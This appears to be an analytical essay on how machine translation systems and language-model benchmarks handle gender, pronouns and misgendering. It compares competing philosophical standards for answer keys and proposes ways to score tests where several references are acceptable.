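A model can vary the gender in its translations more when the source text specifies it than when it doesn't, which is the opposite of what it should do. OPUS-MT did this with a sentence about a mechanic. When the mechanic was "she", it used a feminine noun in 43 of its 128 Spanish translations and a masculine one in most of the rest. When the mechanic was "they", every translation was masculine.

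The researchers also tested versions of OPUS-MT altered to weaken the link between jobs and gender. In Ukrainian, the altered model always translated "mechanic" with a feminine noun, whether the pronoun was "she" or "they". The uncertainty measure correctly registers this as a new bias, since "they" supports the feminine no more than the masculine. A test that only counted feminine forms might have scored it as an improvement.

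The measure has its own weakness in Alex's case. Staliūnaitė and colleagues treat "they" as a pronoun for somebody of unspecified gender and consider only two grammatical genders. Their ideal model would call Alex "contento" half the time and "contenta" the other half, and both might be wrong. A model that always produced the same good neutral wording would have low entropy and could look overconfident. High uncertainty is evidence that a model has detected missing information, but not that any of its translations would suit the person.

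### Offering several translations, or asking

A system that can't determine which gender is meant could show the user more than one translation. GATE, a test set that Rarrick and colleagues published in 2023, pairs ambiguous English sentences with alternative translations in different genders. In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024), Garg and colleagues trained translation models to produce all the grammatically correct gendered versions of an ambiguous sentence. Offering alternatives suits a user who knows the person being described and can pick the right translation.

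The number of versions grows quickly with the number of people in the sentence. Three people of unknown gender give eight combinations of masculine and feminine forms (2 × 2 × 2), or 27 if each person can also have a neutral form. If the system offers only the masculine and feminine, Alex's friend has no correct version to choose.

The system could also ask which forms Alex uses. One question can settle a whole document, and the answer can mix forms, such as feminine for the job title but "papà" for the family word. A daughter translating a letter about her dad can answer, but somebody reading a foreign news article about a stranger usually can't, and would still need a default. Staliūnaitė and colleagues recommend that models ask for clarification or give several outputs in ambiguous cases, but they did not test a system that does either. Current chatbots can ask which forms to use, though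 it is less clear how often they do so without being told to.

### Commercial translators

In a 2023 paper subtitled *How Commercial Machine Translation Fails to Handle (Neo-)Pronouns*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues found that a gender-neutral pronoun in the source often led to errors of grammar or meaning. No one seems to have published a repeat of that test with the services of late 2026. General translation and the handling of neopronouns in English have both improved greatly since 2023, so the old error rates are probably out of date. But the gains in English may not carry over to translation, because a model can write "xem" correctly in English without having to find an Italian equivalent.

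Later evidence about a commercial service mostly concerns the opposite direction, from languages with genderless pronouns into English. Turkish "o" and Finnish "hän" can refer to anyone, so a translator has to avoid adding a gender. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4, among other systems, on 3,950 sentences from six such languages. When a clue in the sentence showed whether the pronoun meant the man or the woman just mentioned, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time and Google Translate 55%. On sentences without a clue, all the systems scored close to zero. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4 chose masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

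The near-zero scores depend partly on an unusual answer key, which translates the neutral pronoun as "one", as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy." Zahraei and Emami avoided "they" because it could mean both people. That worry is sensible in this sentence, but few translators would think of "one", and it would be a poor choice for Alex. A version of mBART that Zahraei and Emami trained on similar examples reached 87.6%, so a system can learn the convention, but this doesn't show that readers would prefer it. The preference for "he" doesn't depend on the key in this way, so it is stronger evidence of a fault.

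### Choosing a form from a voice

When somebody says "I'm happy" to a speech translator, the Italian must usually be "sono contento" (masculine) or "sono contenta" (feminine). The system could use the speaker's voice to decide. This would work for many people, but it would give the wrong form to a trans woman with a deep voice, and it would fail any speaker who wants neither form.

Current systems may not even rely on the voice to judge a speaker's gender. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested five speech models on passages read by synthetic male and female voices. The passages covered stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics and contained no gendered words for the speaker. The topic influenced every model's answer when it was asked the speaker's gender. OpenAI's model contradicted the voice 2% of the time when the topic was stereotypical of the voice's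 gender, and 90% of the time when it was stereotypical of the other gender.

The study shows that a model may assign gender from irrelevant evidence when a task forces a choice. Its translation task was only into English and kept the first person, so the models almost never had to use a gendered word. The results therefore don't measure how often speech translators choose the wrong gendered ending in Italian or Spanish.

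The paper starts from the premise that a faithful system should use the gender a speaker's voice suggests. Its ethics statement, however, warns that inferring gender from a voice assumes gender is binary and audible, and doesn't endorse the practice. This caution is justified, because a model could pass the main test by ignoring the topic and still misgender every speaker whose voice doesn't match their gender identity. A person speaking into a translation app, unlike the reader of a foreign news article, knows which gendered forms they want, so the app could ask once and save the answer.

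## Whose view of a person's gender should the answer key follow?

Suppose a newspaper profiles Marion, a trans woman who goes by "she". Her daughter Leah tells the reporter, "My dad taught me to drive." If a researcher turns the profile into a test item, the answer key has to list the acceptable words for Marion. The researcher could base the key on Marion's own account of her gender, on her sex, or on the words that Leah and the reporter used. Some philosophers would prefer gender-neutral words for everyone.

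Misgendering is usually defined by comparing the words used with the person's gender identity, so the definition already favours the person's own account. The philosopher Byrne (2023) avoids the term in *Pronoun Problems* for a related reason. He argues that it sounds like a factual mistake about someone's gender, but that people apply it to any use of "he" for a trans woman, whatever they believe about who counts as a woman.

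### The person's own account

The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher argues in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) that trans people have authority over their own gender. Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, explains that for Bettcher, saying "I am a woman" is an act of taking on a category rather than a report that the speaker meets certain criteria. The category then helps make sense of what the speaker does and why. Bettcher was describing how people talk in some trans communities. Woollard extends the account to other places that have adopted the same practice, and thinks more places should adopt it.

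On this view, others have an ethical duty to accept what Marion says about her gender. The legal scholar McNamarah argues for a similar duty by comparing misgendering to historical practices that marked people as inferior, such as addressing Black people only by their first names, leaving out women's professional titles and deliberately mangling the names of ethnic minorities. The comparison fits deliberate misgendering better than a mistake by a person or a program, although a mistake can also hurt.

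One objection is that people can be wrong about themselves. *The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority* (2017) criticizes the idea that a person always knows their own gender best, because that idea assumes people are unrealistically reliable. The philosopher Graham Bex-Priestley imagines a man who lives peacefully but says that being a man means being committed to war and violence. By his own explanation, he seems not to be a man.

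Woollard agrees that a claim about one's gender can fail, but argues that outsiders almost never know enough to judge. The man's answer is probably a poor summary of something he finds hard to put into words, just as someone who has to explain on the spot why they love their partner might mention only that he does the dishes. Woollard makes an exception for the person who killed five people at a queer nightclub in Colorado in 2022, whose lawyers said days later that their client was non-binary. Woollard doubts the claim was sincere, and thinks that even if it was, others may reasonably believe it failed.

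Philosophers also disagree about whether it is enough to act as if you accept a person's account of their own gender. In an example by Gus Turyn, Dana misgenders Chris, who is non-binary, and Chris corrects her. Dana says "they" for the rest of the evening but privately believes that Chris is really a man. Turyn argues that this belief wrongs Chris. A benchmark can't detect this kind of wrong because it scores only words, and Dana used the right pronoun after Chris corrected her.

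An answer key faces a greater difficulty when a person's gender identity and their wishes about pronouns support different answers. The rapper Angel Haze identifies as genderqueer, a term for people who are not exclusively men or women. Byrne quotes a 2016 interview in which Haze complained of sounding "like four people" in articles that used "they", and did not mind "him" or "her". Dembroff and Wodak (2018), in *He/She/They/Ze*, nevertheless hold that "he" and "she" are wrong for Haze, because they think our duties about pronouns depend on identity and not on preferences. For a benchmark, the stated preference seems a better guide, because a key meant to respect Haze should not reject a pronoun that Haze accepts.

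### Sex

Byrne argues that "she" and "he" convey a creature's sex. People use the same pronouns for animals, and "she" is right for a mare and wrong for a stallion. He also imagines a bathroom containing only a person plucking their eyebrows and a cat licking itself, where "Every animal in the bathroom is grooming herself" is correct only if both are female. A single rule seems to cover both, and nobody thinks the cat has a gender identity.

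Byrne therefore calls "he" the "linguistically correct" pronoun for a trans woman and "she" her "courtesy" pronoun, but he doesn't conclude that people should usually say "he". His main example is Tom, a bearded trans man whose colleagues mostly don't know that he is trans. Calling Tom "she" at work would be "cruel and a gratuitous invasion of his privacy". However, Byrne thinks two close friends who know Tom's history could say "she" without wronging him if they were privately discussing what testosterone might do to his health.

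According to Byrne, the philosopher Kathleen Stock also uses courtesy pronouns by default, but not for trans women who assault women. In *The Importance of Referring to Human Sex in Language* (2022), Stock defends the biological meanings of "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Law & Contemporary Problems Symposium on "Sex in Law" Publishes Disputed Article* quotes her argument that abandoning them would deprive people of "immensely valuable tools" for analysis and explanation. The feminist writer Sheila Jeffreys goes further and reserves "she" for female people, out of respect for what women have survived.

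Dembroff and Wodak reply that biology is irrelevant to why misgendering is wrong. In 2015 Mark Latham, a former leader of the Australian Labor Party, publicly called Catherine McGregor, a trans woman who was a senior military officer, "he". They argue that, whatever McGregor's chromosomes were, Latham's "he" expressed disrespect and implied that others could keep her out of women's spaces and groups.

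Byrne answers that a person's sex doesn't settle what they are entitled to. For instance, a father can take his small daughter into the men's bathroom, so calling someone female doesn't imply that they must stay out. This is logically right, but less convincing as an account of conversation. Byrne notes that opponents of trans women in women's sport often call a trans athlete "he". He takes this as evidence that "he" conveys sex, but these speakers are also arguing about what the athlete is entitled to.

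Byrne's history of pronouns also gives a reason to doubt his account of what they mean. He says there was never a time when people routinely called transsexuals by the pronouns of their sex. When *The Sunday People*, a British newspaper, exposed the model April Ashley as transsexual in 1961, it put "her" in scare quotes in the headline but used feminine pronouns in the story. If speakers have long used "she" this way, one could argue that the word has come to mean something broader than female sex. Byrne attributes the usage to courtesy, and we can't tell from usage alone which explanation is right.

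He avoids the question of whether a trans woman is a woman because he thinks the pronoun raises the same problems either way. Elsewhere he has argued that "woman" is a purely biological category. Dembroff disputes this in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*.

### The words of the speaker or source

A reporter who changed Leah's "my dad" to "my mum" would misquote her. Translators and editors have a similar duty to keep the writer's wording, even when it is unwelcome to the person described. Christine Benvenuto's spouse, Tracey, came out as transgender after more than twenty years of marriage. In a memoir that Byrne quotes, Benvenuto is asked about Tracey, "What does she say?" and answers, "I have asked him. He says…" The passage is about that difference in pronouns, so a translator who made them all feminine would lose its point.

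Courts sometimes need a witness's own words too. Byrne describes the case of Maria MacLachlan, whom Tara Wolf assaulted in London in 2017. At the trial, the judge told MacLachlan to call Wolf, who is a trans woman, "she" or "the defendant". MacLachlan said she tried to but was nervous and kept saying "he". The judge reportedly called this "bad grace" and gave it as one reason for refusing her compensation.

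In December 2021, the official guidance for judges in England and Wales changed to acknowledge that a victim of domestic abuse or sexual violence by a trans person may understandably use the pronouns of that person's sex at birth, and that making the victim change them could interfere with the evidence. This exception applies only to some witnesses. It gives a reporter a reason to quote the witness accurately, but no reason to use the same pronoun outside the quotation.

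A text that follows its source faithfully can repeat the source's misgendering. Suppose a hostile neighbour calls Marion "he". Quotation marks show that the word is the neighbour's, but a paraphrase does not. Byrne points out that somebody who reports "The farmer said that she is in the field" is also committed to "she" being right. A reporter who writes "The neighbour said that he played loud music" likewise seems to accept "he" for Marion. This is a good reason for a program that summarizes the article to change the pronoun, or use Marion's name, when it paraphrases the quotation.

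### Neutral words for everyone

Dembroff and Wodak would eventually like English speakers to stop using "he" and "she" for anyone. They argue that people have a duty not to deny a person's gender, but no duty to affirm it. A reporter who calls Marion "the driver" neither affirms nor denies that she is a woman. Likewise, Finnish speakers use one pronoun for everybody without misgendering anyone.

One of Dembroff and Wodak's arguments is about privacy. John, a gay man who has not come out at work, mentions a holiday with his partner, and a colleague asks, "Oh, is she looking forward to the sun?" John must then either disclose something private or mislead the colleague. They also argue that "she" suggests a person's gender is relevant to everything about them. They imagine a language with one pronoun for thin people and another for fat people, in which nobody could say that a novelist had won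 the Booker Prize without mentioning the novelist's weight.

Gendered pronouns also create problems for people whose gender changes often. Dembroff and Wodak describe Paige Abendroth, who reported switching between "guy mode" and "female mode" several times a day. Even close friends could not always tell which pronoun was right.

Some trans people object to neutral pronouns for themselves. The writer Julia Serano, who prefers "she", complains that people seem to use "ze" and "hir" only when discussing trans people. If a newspaper calls other women "she" and Marion "they", readers may conclude that it does not consider her a woman. Dembroff and Wodak accept this point. They recommend that speakers first use "they" for people who are not vulnerable to misgendering, and say that for now the pronoun can seriously wrong a trans woman. Saguy, Williams and colleagues, together with Dembroff and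 Wodak, defend a similar proposal in *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*. As the title indicates, they do not expect the change to be immediate.

Even after such a change, Marion could still tell people that she is a woman. In a later chapter, *How Much Gender is Too Much Gender?*, Dembroff and Wodak propose dropping gendered pronouns, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", endings such as "-ess", and "man" as a word for people in general. They would keep nouns like "woman" and "sister", which speakers can leave out when gender isn't relevant.

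They also discuss the practical objection that "he" and "she" help people tell Romeo from Juliet. They reply that separate pronouns for Black and white people would help readers tell Obama from Trump, but nobody would think this justified having such pronouns. This is a good reply to the moral objection, but it doesn't make neutral texts easier to follow. The crowdworkers in Cao and Daumé III's study became less accurate when the pronouns were neutral, and a program might have the same trouble.

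In 2018 Dembroff and Wodak left open whether their arguments extended to the family words "mother" and "father". *Gender-neutrality and family leave policies* builds on their work to argue against leave policies that refer to gender-specific parenting roles. Telling Leah to say "my parent" would be much more intrusive than having an employer write "parental leave", which is easy to do.

### Marion's profile under the four standards

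Suppose that Marion is happy for Leah to call her "dad". The table shows how each standard applies to the profile.

| Wording | Marion's own account | Sex | Speaker or source | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's pronoun for Marion | "she" | "he" in Byrne's linguistic sense, with "she" as a courtesy | a translator or editor keeps the reporter's choice | "they" in the long run, "she" or her name for now |
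| "My dad" in Leah's quotation | keep | keep | keep | probably keep |
| "Leah's dad" in the reporter's own words | acceptable, since Marion accepts it | acceptable | acceptable, since Leah says it | unsettled, perhaps "parent" |
| "A woman" in the reporter's own words | correct | incorrect if the word has the meaning Stock defends | a translator or editor keeps it | acceptable where relevant |

In an ordinary profile, people who hold any of the four standards could accept "she" from the reporter and "my dad" from Leah. That is more agreement than the public argument about pronouns suggests, though Jeffreys would refuse "she". Byrne permits "she" but doesn't think there is a general duty to use it, while Woollard would say that rejecting Marion's account of her gender almost always wrongs her.

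The standards conflict more when people's wishes conflict. If Marion hated the word "dad", Leah's quotation would still be accurate. The reporter could leave out the quotation or write that Marion taught her daughter to drive, but could not quote Leah as saying "mum". A rewriting program has the same options, unless somebody has asked it for an exact translation.

They also conflict when the article concerns sex. In a story about Marion's prostate cancer, Byrne would want the reporter to make her sex clear. A reporter who follows Marion's own account can do this too, by writing that she is a trans woman and has a prostate. The remaining disagreement is whether a pronoun may convey the same information against her wishes.

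### What evidence can settle

Researchers could test several claims in this debate. Byrne's account of "she" is partly a claim about how English speakers understand the word, so researchers could give people short texts about a person referred to as "she" and ask what they infer about the person's body, identity and way of life. They could also check whether readers of Marion's profile take "they" as a sign that the newspaper doesn't consider her a woman.

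Dembroff and Wodak's argument about stereotypes also rests partly on research in which children who grew up speaking Hebrew, which marks gender heavily, learned their own gender earlier than children who spoke English or Finnish. But families who speak these languages differ in other ways too. Dembroff and Wodak acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive, and that the lack of grammatical gender in Finnish and Turkish has not prevented sexism.

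How misgendering affects people is also an empirical question. The Trevor Project's one-time survey couldn't show whether respecting young people's pronouns prevents suicide attempts, but a study that followed the same people over time would give better evidence.

Even strong evidence of harm would not persuade everyone. Bex-Priestley describes opponents who could accept that misgendering leads to depression and suicide but still insist that speaking the truth matters more. On the other side, Dembroff and Wodak think it wrong to call Haze "she" even if Haze doesn't mind, so evidence that Haze is unharmed would not change their conclusion. A survey also cannot establish whether Marion's wishes or Leah's should come first when Leah describes her own childhood.

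A benchmark designer therefore has to choose a standard partly on moral grounds, and should state which one the key follows. For most texts, it seems best to follow the person's own account of their gender where the reporter is speaking, and the speaker's words inside quotations. People who prefer the other standards can often accept the resulting answers, and annotators don't have to guess about anyone's body.

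### Former names and past events

Marion began driving buses in 1985, decades before she transitioned, and her employer knew her by another name. The profile needs a way to refer to her in that period.

Woollard discusses a similar case. Sam sincerely said that she was a man until 2022, when she came out as a trans woman. She may now say that she was always a woman, which Woollard takes as a claim about how best to make sense of her past, not a report of what she said at the time. But Sam's gender may instead have changed in 2022, and other people are usually not entitled to decide which history is correct. Whether "She was a man until 2022" is right therefore depends on which trans woman it describes.

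Under a strict sex standard, the pronoun would never change. According to Byrne, doctors in the 1960s used a patient's original pronouns for the time before surgery and otherwise used the ones that fitted how the patient lived, which matches neither approach. Following the source means keeping a 1985 newspaper caption as printed if the profile reproduces it, but the reporter need not copy its wording elsewhere.

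Woollard also considers what others could have known before Sam came out. In 2020 Sam described some of her experiences to Anna, a trans woman, who recognized them from her own life. Woollard thinks Anna could reasonably suspect that Sam might be happier as a woman, but could not truly believe that Sam was one until Sam claimed it. A language model that read Sam's messages from 2020 would have much weaker grounds than Anna. Calling Sam "she" based on a few hints would be unsupported gendering, even though "she" later turned out to be right.

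The first principle of the Trans Journalists Association's *Stylebook and Coverage Guide* (2023) is that self-identification is "paramount". The guide tells journalists not to guess anyone's gender identity or pronouns and never to out a source. For breaking news, it advises them to "write around outdated or false details". It has separate entries on writing about someone's past, deadnames, old news coverage that misgenders a person, and sources who misgender someone now, and it also covers people with several pronouns.

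It is often easy to leave out a detail. "Marion joined the company in 1985" is accurate without her former name. A test that requires a pronoun in a particular gap rules out this kind of omission.

A program that has to find Marion's employment record may still need her former name. It could search under the old name and then write only "Marion", which would avoid both leaving out part of her career and outing her.

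### Company and government rules

Institutions have adopted conflicting rules, many of which cover only particular situations. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg report that in February 2022 TikTok banned content that targets trans or non-binary people through misgendering or deadnaming. Because the rule concerns attacks, it presumably wouldn't apply to Leah's affectionate "my dad".

New York City requires employers to use the name, pronouns and title a person identifies with, regardless of the person's appearance, medical history or identity documents. The examples in the city's guidance include neopronouns. Byrne objects that the law applies to private conversations about a person who isn't there. He also says the law should not force people to call somebody a doctor, especially somebody who isn't one, and asks whether pronouns are any different.

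The US federal government adopted a sex standard for its own work in 2025. On 20 January, President Trump signed an order that defined sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It required agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender" in their policies and documents, and to apply the definition to passports. A week later, an order on the armed forces called for an end to "invented and identification-based pronoun usage". Both orders were addressed to the government, so they did not set rules for how newspapers write about Marion.

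A July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It listed "transgenderism" among the ideas it associated with diversity programmes. One of its examples of bias was a model that had said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Hardly anyone would defend that answer, and Byrne assumes that even Dembroff and Wodak would set aside the duty not to misgender if somebody's life depended on it.

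The order gave no rule for choosing a pronoun in an ordinary sentence. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on putting the order's principles into contracts, but a benchmark designer can't derive an answer key from a requirement to be neutral. Byrne thinks "he" conveys a truth about a trans woman, while Woollard thinks the practice of tying gender to sex rests on false beliefs, so each would probably regard an answer key based on the other's view as ideological.

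### Medical records

In medicine, a patient's sex and anatomy can matter even to someone who fully accepts the patient's account of their gender. A trans man may be "Mr" and "he", have an "M" on his identity card and still need cervical screening. International standards of care recommend that doctors offer trans people cancer screening for the organs they have, and follow local guidelines for cisgender women when screening the cervix, breasts, ovaries and womb. A form with a single box for "M" or "F" can't record all of this.

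A 2026 decision in Canada shows what can happen when staff rely on such a box. The British Columbia Human Rights Tribunal found that the medical laboratory company LifeLabs and its subsidiary Excelleris had discriminated against three transgender and non-binary patients in 2019. According to The Advocate's *A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork. Lab staff demanded a gender they weren’t* (2026), staff told Noa Moses, who is non-binary, that they would not draw blood unless Moses chose male or female. They asked about Moses's gender where other patients could hear, and tried unsuccessfully to phone Moses's doctor to find out which marker to use.

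Another patient, Devan Snow, had a similar conversation within earshot of other patients. LifeLabs refused to update Snow's gender information and instead used Snow's sex assigned at birth. The tribunal awarded the three patients a combined C$32,000 for injury to their dignity, feelings and self-respect, and compensation for lost wages and expert evidence.

A laboratory can have a good reason to ask about sex, since the normal range for some blood tests differs between men and women. But hormone treatment can change some of these values, so neither the sex recorded at birth nor the current marker always gives the right range. Staff could ask privately for the information a test requires and separately ask how to address the patient, but Moses instead had to choose a marker in front of other people.

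Family words in official records can also differ from the words that fit a person's gender. *De-gendering and de-sexing motherhood* explains that a UK birth certificate names whoever gave birth as the "mother". A program should therefore not infer from the certificate that this parent is a woman or wants a letter addressed to "Mum".

Language models can also draw the wrong medical conclusions from a patient's gender identity. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose which of two invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender, should get an appointment. The profiles gave each patient's name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. The researchers used 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of appointment and presented each pair in both orders.

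The OpenAI and Google models gave the transgender patient significantly more appointments for mental health and for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care. When the researchers asked directly, all seven models responded that both patients should be treated equally. Giving both patients symptoms of equal urgency reduced the differences but did not remove them.

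Hirsch and colleagues treat any departure from an even split as bias. That is reasonable for mental health, but in gynaecology it is fair only if both patients could need the appointment. A trans man may need a transvaginal ultrasound as much as a cisgender woman does, so preferring her would be a mistake. Preferring her to a trans woman might be sensible, because a trans woman may have no womb or ovaries to examine. The profiles did not list the patients' organs, so a model could only guess which ones they had.

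Llama 3 70B made a clearer error when explaining why it passed over a transgender patient for a transvaginal ultrasound. Its stated reason was that gender-affirming care had made the procedure unnecessary, but much of that care, which includes hormones and many kinds of surgery, leaves the womb and ovaries in place. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, and all seven models are well behind those of late 2026. Still, a model could make this mistake while using the patient's pronouns correctly, so a pronoun test would not detect it.

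## How should a test be scored when several references are reasonable?

A reporter who calls Marion "she", "Marion" or "Leah's dad" is right each time, but an answer key with a single entry would mark two of those as errors. A designer can instead give each item an accepted set, which lists every reference that counts as correct. The test will penalize good writing if the set is too narrow and pass almost any system if it is too wide.

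It helps to derive the set of acceptable references from a written rule instead of asking annotators what sounds right. Under the procedure described here, the system's own sentences follow the person's account of their gender, while quotations keep the speaker's words. A designer who prefers another standard would change the entries in the set but could keep the steps.

### What does the text establish?

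For each item, the designer records who is speaking, what the task is, and what the text shows about the person's pronouns. These notes determine which pronouns the test accepts.

| What the text shows | Example | Accepted pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| The person's stated pronouns | Ana's email signature has "she/her" | "she" |
| Only a pronoun that somebody else used | A colleague writes, "Casey left his coat here" | "he" when rewriting the message, "he" or "they" in a new text |
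| Several stated sets | DeShanna Neal's profile has "she/they" | "she" and "they" |
| Conflicting cues | Ana's signature has "she/her", but a colleague calls her "he" | "she", with "he" only when quoting the colleague |
| Nothing | "My cousin is a librarian" | "they" |

A system can also repeat the name or leave out the pronoun in any of these cases. The test should record this as avoidance, not as an error.

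The task matters most in Casey's case. Someone who asks to shorten a message hasn't asked to change the pronoun, and the colleague may have chosen "he" with care. In a new text, such as a staff biography, the company would repeat a pronoun that might be wrong, so "they" is a reasonable precaution. A test designer could require "he" in both tasks and would seldom be wrong, since most people know their colleagues' pronouns.

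If two colleagues use different pronouns for Casey and Casey hasn't stated any, the text doesn't show whether one colleague is mistaken or Casey uses both. Accepting either pronoun in a new text would give credit for a guess, so it seems better to accept only "they" or the name.

The designer should also save the reason for each entry. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so the link between rule and label is lost. If the reasons are saved, a designer who changes the rule about colleagues' pronouns can find every item it affects. Entries about real people also need a date, because their pronouns may change.

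### A separate set for nouns and titles

The pronoun "she" doesn't show whether Marion is "dad" or "mum", so nouns need their own accepted set. MisgenderMender, the dataset about public figures, derived each person's nouns from their pronouns, which makes it unreliable for families. A better record lists each noun with the speaker and the relationship. For Marion, the test would accept "dad" from Leah, "Leah's dad" from anyone, and "woman" because she has said she is one, but would reject "Mr". Her full name is always acceptable, including when nobody has given her title.

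Often the text gives only a pronoun. If Ana's signature has "she/her" and a system calls her somebody's "sister", the system will usually be right, but it has gone beyond the text. A designer could permit this inference, but the report should still count it separately, because "sister" is a much safer guess for Ana than for a cousin whose pronouns nobody has mentioned.

A second person needs to check these records. In Hossain and colleagues' dataset, the actor Elliot Page's profile has masculine and neutral terms, but two examples printed in the paper use feminine terms for him. This is probably a slip in the tables, but the same error in an answer key used for scoring would count the wrong nouns as correct in every item about him.

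### Sorting the errors

Suppose a system has to summarize "My dad is a nurse. She works nights." for a newsletter. In the designer's notes, the dad is a trans woman who goes by "she" and likes being called "dad". The text already contains both words, so the system doesn't need the notes to get the item right.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| The writer's dad is a nurse, and she works nights. | correct |
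| The writer's dad is a nurse who works nights. | correct, with avoidance |
| The writer's dad is a nurse, and he works nights. | misgendering |
| The writer's mum is a nurse, and she works nights. | noun outside the accepted set |
| The writer's dad is a nurse, and a colleague works nights. | wrong coreference |
| Her dad is a nurse who works nights. | unsupported gendering of the writer, with avoidance |

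A grader that checks only the main person would miss the error in the last summary, because it contains no mistakes about the dad.

A system can also link a reference to the wrong person and still be scored as free of misgendering. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-4 correct a sentence about a woman born in 1846 who became a missionary in China. GPT-4 had Elliot Page's profile and treated her as Page, so its edit described a Canadian actor who was born in 1846 and worked as a missionary. The human annotators correctly marked the result as containing no misgendering. They also marked it as an unnecessary edit, which is the only sign of the error in the scores.

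Each kind of error should have its own rate, calculated only over cases where that error is possible. The denominator for misgendering is the people whose gender or pronouns the item establishes, and for unsupported gendering it is the people whose gender or pronouns are left open. One text may contain several errors, so graders should be able to give it several labels. In the human check by Subramonian and colleagues, one wrong pronoun anywhere in a text overrode the other pronoun labels. That is sensible for counting misgendering, but with only one label per text it would hide any avoidance or wrong coreference in the rest.

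The grader also has to read enough of each text. Subramonian and colleagues stopped each continuation after 50 tokens, because about 95% of a small model's texts contained a pronoun by then. That length is enough to find a first pronoun, but a test of a letter-writing tool should use whole letters.

### Two systems whose ranking reverses

Suppose a test has 100 items. System A always writes "they". System B does well with "he" and "she" but often fails with "they", and it assigns a gender when there is no evidence for one.

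| What the text establishes | Items | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" or "she" stated | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| "They" stated | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Two sets allowed, six of them including "they" | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 0 |

These counts require a system to use a stated pronoun where there is one. The total scores depend on which items the designer includes and when "they" is acceptable:

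| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 70 items with "he" or "she" | 0% | 100% |
| All 100 items, "they" always accepted | 100% | 86% |
| All 100 items, stated pronouns required | 26% | 86% |

The ranking reverses because of 74 items in which the person's stated pronouns don't include "they". These are the 70 items with "he" or "she" and four of the items with two sets of pronouns. System A writes "they" in all 74. One rule counts all of these answers as correct and the other counts none, so A's score changes by 74 points. B's score stays at 86% because both rules mark the same 14 answers wrong. B fails to write "they" for nine people who use it and guesses the gender of five people when the text doesn't establish it.

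The designer would have to accept "they" in 60 of the 74 items (about 81%) for A to tie with B. The ranking therefore depends on the general policy on "they" rather than on a few debatable items.

Even when the test requires stated pronouns, the ranking depends on how much weight each group gets. If the four groups count equally, A averages 65% (0, 100, 60 and 100) and B averages 60% (100, 40, 100 and 0). This puts A ahead again, although it never used the right pronoun for anyone in the largest group.

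Separate rates make this easier to understand. Assume that B's nine mistakes with "they" were all "he" or "she", and that both systems always used a pronoun and linked it to the right person.

| Result | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| "He" or "she" for someone who doesn't use it | 0 of 95 | 9 of 95 |
| "They" for someone who has stated only other pronouns | 74 of 74 | 0 of 74 |
| Unsupported gendering | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
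| Avoidance | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Wrong coreference | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

As Kotek and colleagues acknowledge, some people would count the second row as misgendering, which would raise A's misgendering rate from zero to 78%. Keeping the row separate lets readers decide whether to count it.

The rates are also more useful to a buyer than the totals. A company writing to customers who have registered their pronouns would find A useless, and B unacceptable for customers who use "they". For letters about strangers, A is clearly better. An index that averages many measures, like the one by Shan and colleagues, can't show this difference.

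### Can a system pass by being vague?

Accepted sets can reward vagueness. System A scores 100% because a test that always accepts "they" can't distinguish a system that uses the pronoun appropriately from one that uses it regardless of the text. The designer can prevent this by accepting "they" only where the evidence supports it. When the test requires stated pronouns, System A's score falls to 26%.

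A third system that never uses pronouns and just repeats people's names is harder to score. It misgenders nobody and makes no errors under the rules above, so only its avoidance rate of 100% would indicate a problem. A designer shouldn't simply set a maximum rate, because some texts read well without pronouns and some people prefer to be referred to by name. Comparing how often the system omits pronouns for people who use "she" and for people who use "xe" is more informative.

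A system can be vague about other things too. It could turn "Marion taught her daughter to drive" into "A relative gave driving lessons", which contains no gender error but loses most of the information. To detect this, the designer can write a few questions that the original answers, such as who taught whom, and check whether people can answer them from the system's version.

Sometimes the vague wording is the right one. In the five items that establish nothing, "they" is exactly as specific as the evidence allows.

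### People who use several sets

For someone with two sets of pronouns, the simplest test checks that every pronoun in a text belongs to one of them. In the example, B could have passed all ten of these items by writing only "he" and "she". A single short text can't show whether a system would use both sets for someone who wants both.

Suppose the item includes an invented preference, since a profile line doesn't reveal one: Neal wants people to use both "she" and "they". The designer could have the system write ten separate texts. If the system chose one pronoun set at random for each text, with equal probability, all ten would use the same set only about 0.2% of the time. Ten texts with "she" would therefore be strong evidence that the system ignores "they".

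Switching between a person's pronouns within a text should not count as an error, but it can confuse readers. In "Neal said she had brought their notes", the notes might belong to somebody else. A writer can avoid this by using one set of pronouns within a sentence and switching only between paragraphs. Evaluators should penalize only switches that make readers lose track of who is who, which they can identify by asking readers who each pronoun refers to. If the person has a rule for when to use each pronoun, the test item should include it.

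### Deliberate mismatches and quotations

Benchmarks can deliberately include noun-pronoun mismatches, ideally in groups of similar items. One item might be "My dad is a nurse. She works nights." A second would replace "she" with "he", to show whether the system can handle the sentence at all. A third could be "My dad is covering for Ana this week. She works nights," where "she" is most likely Ana. A system that attaches every pronoun to "dad" would pass the first two and fail the third, while one that requires all gendered words to agree would fail the first.

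When a system's output includes a quotation, the grader should check the quoted words against the source and the rest of the text against the set of accepted references. A news summary can therefore quote Ana's landlord calling her "he" but should use "she" in its own sentences.

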